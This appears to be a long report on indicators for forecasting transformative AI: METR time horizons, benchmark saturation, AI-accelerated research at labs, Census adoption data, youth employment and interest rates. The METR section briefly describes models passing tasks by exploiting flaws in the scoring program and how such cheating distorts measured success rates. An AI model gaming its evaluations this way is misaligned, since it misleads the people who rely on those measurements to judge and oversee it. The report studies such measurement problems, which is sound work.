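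They used 59 games from the American college basketball tournament and 15 Metaculus questions on subjects such as elections and bankruptcies. For each game, the small model GPT-5.4 nano wrote nine forecasts, each from a different combination of scouting reports on the two teams. For each Metaculus question, GPT-5 nano wrote 30 forecasts, each after its own web searches. The researchers then collected cruxes in three ways:

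- They asked a model in advance where the forecasts would disagree.
- They extracted the facts on which one randomly chosen forecast relied.
- They compared the forecasts in pairs and extracted the facts on which they differed.

The comparison of pairs served as the standard for the other two methods. The researchers took at most 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. They also shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, which gives the overlap to expect if the lists were interchangeable.

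| | Named in advance | Shuffled | From one forecast | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

An overlap below the shuffled figure means that the cruxes the model named resembled one another more than they resembled the real disagreements, not that the model would have done better by guessing. Before Iowa State's game against Kentucky, for instance, it asked whether free throws would be decisive. One disagreement the researchers found in its forecasts was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

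Vague wording explains only part of the mismatch. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes on the games, the share of cruxes stating a value rose from 32% to 97%, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. Missing information may explain some of the Metaculus result, because the model naming the cruxes saw only the question, not the search results. For the games, however, it read all the scouting reports. Three other models also scored below the shuffled figure on the games. The size of the mismatch is less certain, because a second set of predicted cruxes changed the Metaculus gap by about ten percentage points.

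This is a problem for anyone who treats a model's stated cruxes as a guide to its reasoning, but it is less clearly a problem for choosing indicators. The number of turnovers in an earlier game is already on record, so a forecaster should look it up instead of waiting for it to resolve. Some disagreements may have arisen only because the forecasts used different reports, and the three reports on Iowa State gave conflicting win totals. The free throws in the coming game were still unknown, and they could have mattered more to the result. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so their test cannot distinguish a crux that would greatly change a forecast from one that would barely affect it.

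### Targets without a useful price

CruxBench's targets had all resolved by late March 2026, less than seven months after the earliest window opened. Few of them concern transformative AI, and the researchers removed a small set of markets that relied on AI leaderboards because the resolver had trouble finding the data. A model that is good at identifying near-term indicators, such as a court ruling next month, may not be good at choosing indicators for 2040.

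The same method would be hard to apply to a distant or unlikely event. The researchers dropped windows in which the price stayed within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, a rule that would exclude most forecasts of human extinction. If the market price for extinction from AI were 0.25%, matching the forecast of the institute's superforecasters, and an alarming event raised it tenfold, the price would rise by 2.25 points. That is only slightly more than the 1.9 points by which CruxBench's markets moved around a random moment.

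Even a large price change may have several causes. The researchers assume that most of the news in the two days around a resolution is about the crux, but they acknowledge that unrelated news and ordinary fluctuations also affect prices. This could be a serious problem for AI indicators, because a company that releases a new model may publish its benchmark scores, price and safety test results on the same day, and traders could be reacting to any of them.

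Comparing a model's forecasts requires neither a market nor an outcome, so analysts could use the method today on a question about 2040. Reber and colleagues could compare all 36 pairs of forecasts for a basketball game for an estimated six to eight cents, excluding the cost of generating the forecasts. In a demonstration, they had Claude Opus 5.5 write 30 forecasts of whether the price of using the best AI models would halve by the end of 2027. The 435 pairs yielded 86 different cruxes, far more than anyone would want to follow, and the method does not identify which have the highest VOI.

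## Indicators of AI capability

Forecasters mostly track AI progress through a few groups of indicators, which follow a rough causal order. Companies buy computing power and use it to train AI systems. Researchers then test the systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and on long practical tasks. Systems that do well on long tasks may take over some AI research, which could speed up the development of the next systems. The early indicators are easier to count, but the later ones are more relevant to whether AI will transform the economy.

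### Computing power and money

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters treat it as an early sign of capability because models trained with more of it have usually performed better. But developers rarely publish the figure for their best models, so forecasting questions about it have to rely on estimates.

Spending is easier to follow because listed companies report it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). But Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses, and companies change their plans. A question about spending should therefore specify which spending counts and whether planned spending qualifies.

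Forecasters can also get a question about inputs right without learning much about AI. *Best practices for question writing*, an online guide, calls this a trivial pathway. One of its examples is whether, before 2024, the compute behind the largest AI experiment would go two years without growing 32-fold. A forecaster could answer by checking how often anyone runs a very large experiment, without considering what makes such experiments possible or affordable.

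*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) described large gains in AI capability from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, so someone watching only training compute would have missed them.

### Benchmarks that run out

A benchmark score is usually the share of problems a system solves. Bengio and colleagues reported that during 2025 the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25%. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish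 between the best systems (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*).

Saturation is a problem for forecasters because they want a long trend to extrapolate. The 2025 Second Thoughts blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody has yet built the tests that would challenge AI systems two years from now. A question about scores two years ahead must therefore use either an existing test that may be saturated by then or a new one with no history.

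The two Tier 4 scores also come from different sets of problems. The first is from the original 50, and the second is from a corrected set of 43 that Epoch published in June 2026, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction hardly matters for a question about whether any model would pass 50%, but it could decide a question about 95%. If the answer key were wrong for one problem in ten, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would score only 90%.

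Results can also depend on the harness, which is the software that passes problems to a model, manages its memory and collects its answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules players have to discover for themselves. People can solve all of them, while the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like comparison with other models. The higher score is also informative because it measures what the model can do with software that suits it, and customers will use whatever software works best.

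### One scale from many tests

Epoch tries to avoid saturation with its index of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model assumes that every AI system has an ability level and every benchmark a difficulty level, and estimates both from all the available scores. The index can therefore compare systems of very different ability that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other systems' scores link their benchmarks together. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can replace it.

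GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch's index, and Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The points are hard to interpret on their own, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay by Naam from November 2026, cites a rule of thumb that every five points correspond to a doubling in the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. By that rule, Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year would imply a doubling about every four months.

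Because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as new results come in, old scores can change. OpenAI's model o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. That difference is trivial unless it affects how a forecasting question resolves, as it would with a threshold of 142.5. The index is also biased toward problems whose answers are easy to check, since most benchmarks consist of them.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

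METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a more intuitive unit. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Forecasters use it as a sign of how much work AI could do before a person has to step in. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
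2. It runs the AI model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, which a computer can score automatically, and has people review any runs that look like cheating.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes people.

One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*k*). For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours, it is two hours if *k* is 1 but only 30 minutes if *k* is 0.5. Two models can therefore tie on one version and be far apart on the other. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

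A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon isn't the time a model spends working alone. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

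*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Faisal (2026), who relays a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach about 400 hours in a year, compared with about 130 hours if it doubled every seven months.

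A week on METR's tasks may not equal a week of ordinary work. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knows the project may be much faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If these people were too slow by the same factor on every task, the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would be unaffected. The doubling time would be wrong only if this factor varied with task length, which is possible, since METR has the fewest human times for the longest tasks.

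### When the answer depends on METR's choices

The highest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain because there are too few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's February 2026 estimate of a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration that winter was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, although the same problem will presumably return as models improve.

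Changes in METR's method have also changed its estimates. It first gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which used a larger set of tasks, and re-estimated GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in fitting the curve, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Lee's April figure for GPT-5 was 3 hours. METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new version, so a trend across both versions mixes two methods.

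Cheating causes a different ambiguity. A model may get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Suppose that in ten runs of long tasks, a model succeeds without cheating four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if METR leaves those runs out. The same runs could put the success rate for tasks of that length above or below the 50% line. For this reason, METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and did not regard them as robust.

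METR doesn't measure every model. As of September 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A single addition can also change the record abruptly. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Anyone forecasting the record on a particular date has to predict which models METR will have measured by then, as well as AI progress.

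### AI that speeds up AI research

Many forecasters regard the automation of AI research as the most important indicator because AI systems that can do this research may speed up further AI progress. Most of the evidence comes from inside AI companies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

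These rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). The rise in these rates understates progress if staff now hand over harder work, but overstates it if they have learned which tasks the agents can manage.

OpenAI also tracks how much its researchers use the agents. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth a day at list prices. Heavy use suggests researchers find the agents valuable, but it doesn't measure what they produce. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes this point about earlier OpenAI figures, noting that the supply of computing power had grown at the same time.

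METR made the most direct outside check. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and examined Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, that index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called this very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, because they had answered quickly and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

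Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR depends on the company's goodwill for access. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch finds for the field since late 2024, but far from double.

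METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Both could be right, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments.

Naam, who doubts that AI research is close to automation, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on real internal work. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. These comparisons use extrapolated horizons, which may exaggerate the gap. The horizon METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, is about 12 times OpenAI's figure. That is not much more than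 the tenfold difference that Naam says METR expected between newcomers to a task and experts in it. However, OpenAI's agents in October were probably better than that model, so the true gap is probably more than twelvefold.

Naam's 80% figure and OpenAI's 46% can both be accurate. Success in real work seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so agents may complete almost half of three-hour tasks and still fail one in five 15-minute tasks. The result on three-hour tasks matters if people can easily check the work and discard failures, while the failure rate on 15-minute tasks matters if nobody is checking.

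In its November update, METR also tested models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This is a small test of one skill, but choosing what to study is a large part of research, and automatically scored benchmarks can hardly measure it.

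### Milestone maps and dated markers

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed that experts map the milestones on the way to some transformative kind of AI, with arrows from each milestone to the ones it would help bring about. Unlike a trend line, the map shows how one achievement could lead to another. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a "canary", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. If experts think that a flexible memory would help AI systems plan, keep learning and reason about causes, then reaching that milestone should raise the forecast probability of transformative AI more than reaching one that leads to no others.

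The map makes the experts' reasoning visible, so others can dispute a particular arrow. But the arrows are still opinions, and developers may find a route that the map omits. Many milestones are also too vague for people to agree on whether they have been reached. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an earlier article that proposed three canaries: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Deciding whether the first has happened would take a long argument. Chatbots now answer complex queries every day, but people still disagree about what that warns of.

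The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, relies more on numbers it can compare with a dated schedule. Its markers include the time horizon, the uplift AI gives to coding and research, and the revenue of AI companies, which mainly measures adoption. Numbers ahead of schedule are a reason to expect the later stages of the scenario sooner.

The markers can give conflicting results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario (Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), while Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Uplift is also an ambiguous marker, since at Anthropic it could mean the twelvefold gain that staff reported or the roughly twofold gain in the company's index.

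### Wording a capability question

Small differences in wording could have reversed the answers to questions about events that have already happened:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does GPT-5 have a 50% horizon of at least 3.5 hours? | METR's table of January 2026 | METR's original estimate, or its corrected one |
| Did any model score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026? | With OpenAI's memory features | With the standard harness |
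| Was Anthropic's index growing at least 1.8 times as fast as before by October 2026? | Counting the newest unreleased models (1.9) | Without them (1.7) |

A question should therefore specify the version of the test, the set-up, which models count, and who does the measuring. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It was less certain in its private report, where it called a higher factor plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. After reading the private version, METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's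 Risk Report* (2026)). A question that asked only whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold would have had no agreed answer.

"Will AI reach a time horizon of 200 hours by the end of 2027?" leaves most of these details open. A safer version might read:

> By March 31, 2028, will METR publish a central estimate of at least 200 hours for the 50% time horizon of a model that its developer released to the public by December 31, 2027? The estimate must use the task set that METR introduced in November 2026 and count cheating as failure. If METR replaces that task set, estimates on the new one count. The question is void if METR publishes no time horizon for any model released in 2027, or if METR calls values above 200 hours unreliable.

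The extra three months allow for delays, since METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and often takes longer to publish. The question specifies a central estimate because the interval around a value this high could easily run from 80 to 500 hours. Forecasters could also give a median and a range for the longest horizon, so that the forecast doesn't depend on one threshold.

Voiding the question when METR calls its values unreliable would bias forecasters' scores. METR is most likely to do this if AI improves faster than METR can write new tasks, so the question would tend to be voided when progress was fastest. Scores would then come mostly from slower years, and anyone who had expected rapid progress would get no credit for it. Organisers can reduce this bias by asking a second question about whether METR will declare its task set too easy for the best models.

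## Indicators of economic and social effects

AI systems change the economy only once people use them. Firms have to buy a system, reorganise work around it and train their staff. The system has to cost less than doing the work another way, and in fields such as medicine, regulators have to approve it. All of this takes time, so benchmark scores can rise for years before output or employment changes much. Economists often compare AI with electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Forecasters interested in economic and social effects therefore need to track measures such as output and employment as well as capability.

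### Recent values and delays

The table gives recent values for the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) calculated the employment gap from payroll records. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the last four values as baselines for a survey of economists and other forecasters. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or code.

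| Indicator | Latest value | Reason for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 22% (summer 2026) | Firms have to find a use for it |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | 19% (June 2026) | Firms mostly hire less instead of dismissing people |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | Staff have to change how they work |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.9% a year (2025) | Firms have to reorganise |
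| GDP growth | 2.4% a year (2021–2025) | Gains have to spread to many industries |
| AI's share of electricity use | About 1% (2024) | Companies have to build data centres and connect them to power |

The share of work hours assisted by AI is a better guide to productivity than the share of firms using it. If AI makes each assisted hour 20% more productive, using it in 3.35% of work hours raises output per hour across the economy by about 0.7%. Using it in 10% of hours, roughly what economists in the survey expect for 2030, raises output per hour by 2%. Spread over six years, the increase from 0.7% to 2% adds only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

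AI companies' revenue responds sooner, because customers often pay by the month. But private companies rarely publish full accounts, and the figures reported in the press are often "annualised", meaning the latest month's revenue times twelve. If a company earns $1 billion in January and grows by 10% a month, its annualised revenue in December is $34 billion, although it has earned only $21 billion over the year. A forecasting question should specify which figure it uses. Adding up companies' revenues also counts some money twice, since a firm that sells an AI product may pass part of its income to the developer of the underlying model.

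Electricity use can rise before any economic effect, because data centres draw power while companies are still training their models. AI's share of that electricity is hard to measure because the same data centres also run other software. A rise in AI's share could also mean companies are training larger models, with no change in how much people use them.

### The Census question that changed

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023. It first asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and in November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job adverts should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

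Goldschlag reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old wording of the Census question, and was 17.3% in November under the new wording. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share under the old wording grew by 3.9 percentage points over the year to September. At that rate, two more months would have added about 0.7 points, so the new wording probably accounts for more than six points of the 7.3-point increase. A forecasting question written that summer on whether the Census figure would pass 15% by the end of the year would have resolved yes, even though the share under the old wording was probably still below 11%.

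Allen's figures imply that the new wording raised reported adoption by roughly half in professional services (from about 23% to 33%) and more than doubled it in manufacturing (from about 5% to 12%). Forecasters therefore cannot join the two series by multiplying the old figures by a single number. Ramp (2026), a financial software company, reports that a Census economist opposed the change because it interrupted the record of growth since 2023. Ramp supports the new question because back-office uses matter too.

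The new series is now long enough to show a trend. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in the first months under the new wording, and that firms' plans implied 22% within six months. The figure reached 19.8% in early May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, and 22% in August, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Adoption is still shallow, since 57% of the firms using AI early in the series used it in three or fewer business functions.

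Other surveys from late 2025 found much higher figures. Allen compares the Census Bureau's 18% of firms with a survey in which 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and a survey of executives which implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI. He attributes much of the difference to firm size, because large firms adopt AI more often and employ most workers. However, Bonney and colleagues find that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%. The wording of the questions and the choice of respondents probably matter more. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, and around one in ten Census respondents did not know whether theirs did.

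### AI or remote work?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues track 3.5 to 5 million employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

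Earlier editions of the study had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, from a calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Comparing the headline figures would therefore overstate how fast the gap has grown.

Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that remote work may explain much of the fall in early-career hiring. Beginners are harder to supervise and train remotely, so firms may prefer experienced staff. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the jobs that AI can help with. Exposure to remote work and exposure to AI have a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations.

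In a study of 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 when estimated separately. When the researchers estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

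Because the two exposures are so highly correlated, the result depends heavily on the occupations where they differ. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and janitors near the bottom, so neither group helps separate the causes. Lawyers are more exposed to remote work than to AI, while the reverse is true of receptionists. The essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that junior hiring fell more in jobs like lawyers' than in jobs like receptionists'. It also reports that the junior share of hires was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

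Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure to adjust their results for remote work. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| Remote work, college graduates and interest rates | −8 points |

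Adjusting for remote work makes little difference to the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. The last two results are not significant at the 5% level. It is unclear whether to adjust for education at all, because if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The two studies also measure different things, so both could be right. Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hiring up to 2025, which can fall just because firms hire more senior people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count employed young people in the United States up to mid-2026. Data on which firms use AI would be more direct evidence. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Karger and colleagues cite, found a similar fall in early-career employment but no strong link to firms' adoption of generative AI. That counts against AI as the main cause, at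 least in Denmark. However, the American declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and remote work does not obviously explain that pattern.

Time may help to separate the two causes. The main shift to remote work came during the pandemic, so its effect should level off once firms have adjusted, while AI's effect should grow as more firms use it. The gap's growth from 15% to 19% is slight evidence for AI as the cause, although firms may just be slow to adjust their hiring to remote work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet settle the cause. A forecasting question about the size of the gap can still have a clear answer in the meantime, but a yes would be only weak evidence that AI is transforming work.

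### Three speeds of AI progress

The survey by Karger and colleagues, published as a working paper by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research, asks what would happen to the economy if AI advanced at different speeds. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part. They considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

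- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

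An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, but firms did not have to be using it. On average, the economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
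| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8% | 13% | 24% | 10% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Workers' share of national income, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

The economists also expect labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 59% by 2050 in the slow scenario and to 55% in the rapid one. The gap between the two scenarios is equivalent to roughly 10 million people. The fall in the slow scenario is partly due to an ageing population. The richest tenth of households held 71% of wealth in 2023, and the economists expect them to hold 75% by 2050, or 80% if progress is rapid.

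In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for economic growth in the late 2040s is 3.5% a year among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI specialists. These would be large changes, but all have precedents. American growth averaged about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973. All four medians are far below the 30% a year that some writers on transformative AI consider possible.

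### Disagreement about progress and about effects

Karger and colleagues also tested whether economists disagree more about how fast AI will advance or about what it will do to the economy. For an outcome *Y*, such as GDP growth, and a scenario *S*, the total variance is

Var(*Y*) = average of Var(*Y* | *S*) + Var(average of *Y* given *S*)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if everyone knew which scenario had happened. The second comes from not knowing the scenario. The researchers then divided each term into individual economists' own uncertainty and disagreement between economists. For GDP growth in 2025–2029, the shares were:

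| Source of variance | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Effects within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about effects was about fifty times as large as disagreement about progress. For labour-force participation in 2050, the shares were 39.7% for effects and 0.2% for progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree mostly about AI and not economics.

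The calculation probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers asked for ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists who disagree only about whether progress will be slow or moderate can then appear to disagree about its effects. This cannot explain much of the result for growth, since the medians for those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A bigger problem may be that participants interpreted "rapid" differently, for example by imagining excellent software but clumsy robots. The researchers accept this possibility but think it had little influence, because participants' written explanations mostly described similar worlds.

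Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and those who did may have included few people who expect explosive growth. The survey also displayed past values prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to those values. Still, if economists disagree mostly about AI's effects, another benchmark record will do little to narrow their disagreement. Data on adoption, hours worked and productivity would narrow it more.

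### Interest rates as a market forecast

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, propose reading expectations from financial markets. The real interest rate is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. With less saving, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A simple version of the theory is

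*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *h*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. Expected growth of 6% would raise it to 7%, and so would a 4% yearly chance of extinction with growth unchanged.

Long-term real interest rates can be observed every trading day, and traders have money at stake. Three economists present evidence that higher growth expectations raise these rates. In a January 2023 essay, they concluded from the low rates at the time that traders did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, whether it went well or badly.

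One objection is that interest rates also depend on government borrowing, central banks and demand for investment. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push rates up even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy. Expectations about AI could also lower rates, because workers who fear losing their jobs may save more. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term yields on American bonds typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. That does not fit the simple view that each release makes traders expect faster growth, which would tend to raise yields.

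The effect on interest rates may also be too small to detect. If traders share the surveyed economists' beliefs, they see a 14% chance of rapid progress, which would add about one percentage point to growth. That would raise rates by only around 0.1 points when *θ* is 1. Low rates could therefore mean that traders doubt rapid progress, or that they expect it but doubt its effect on growth.

### Counting harms

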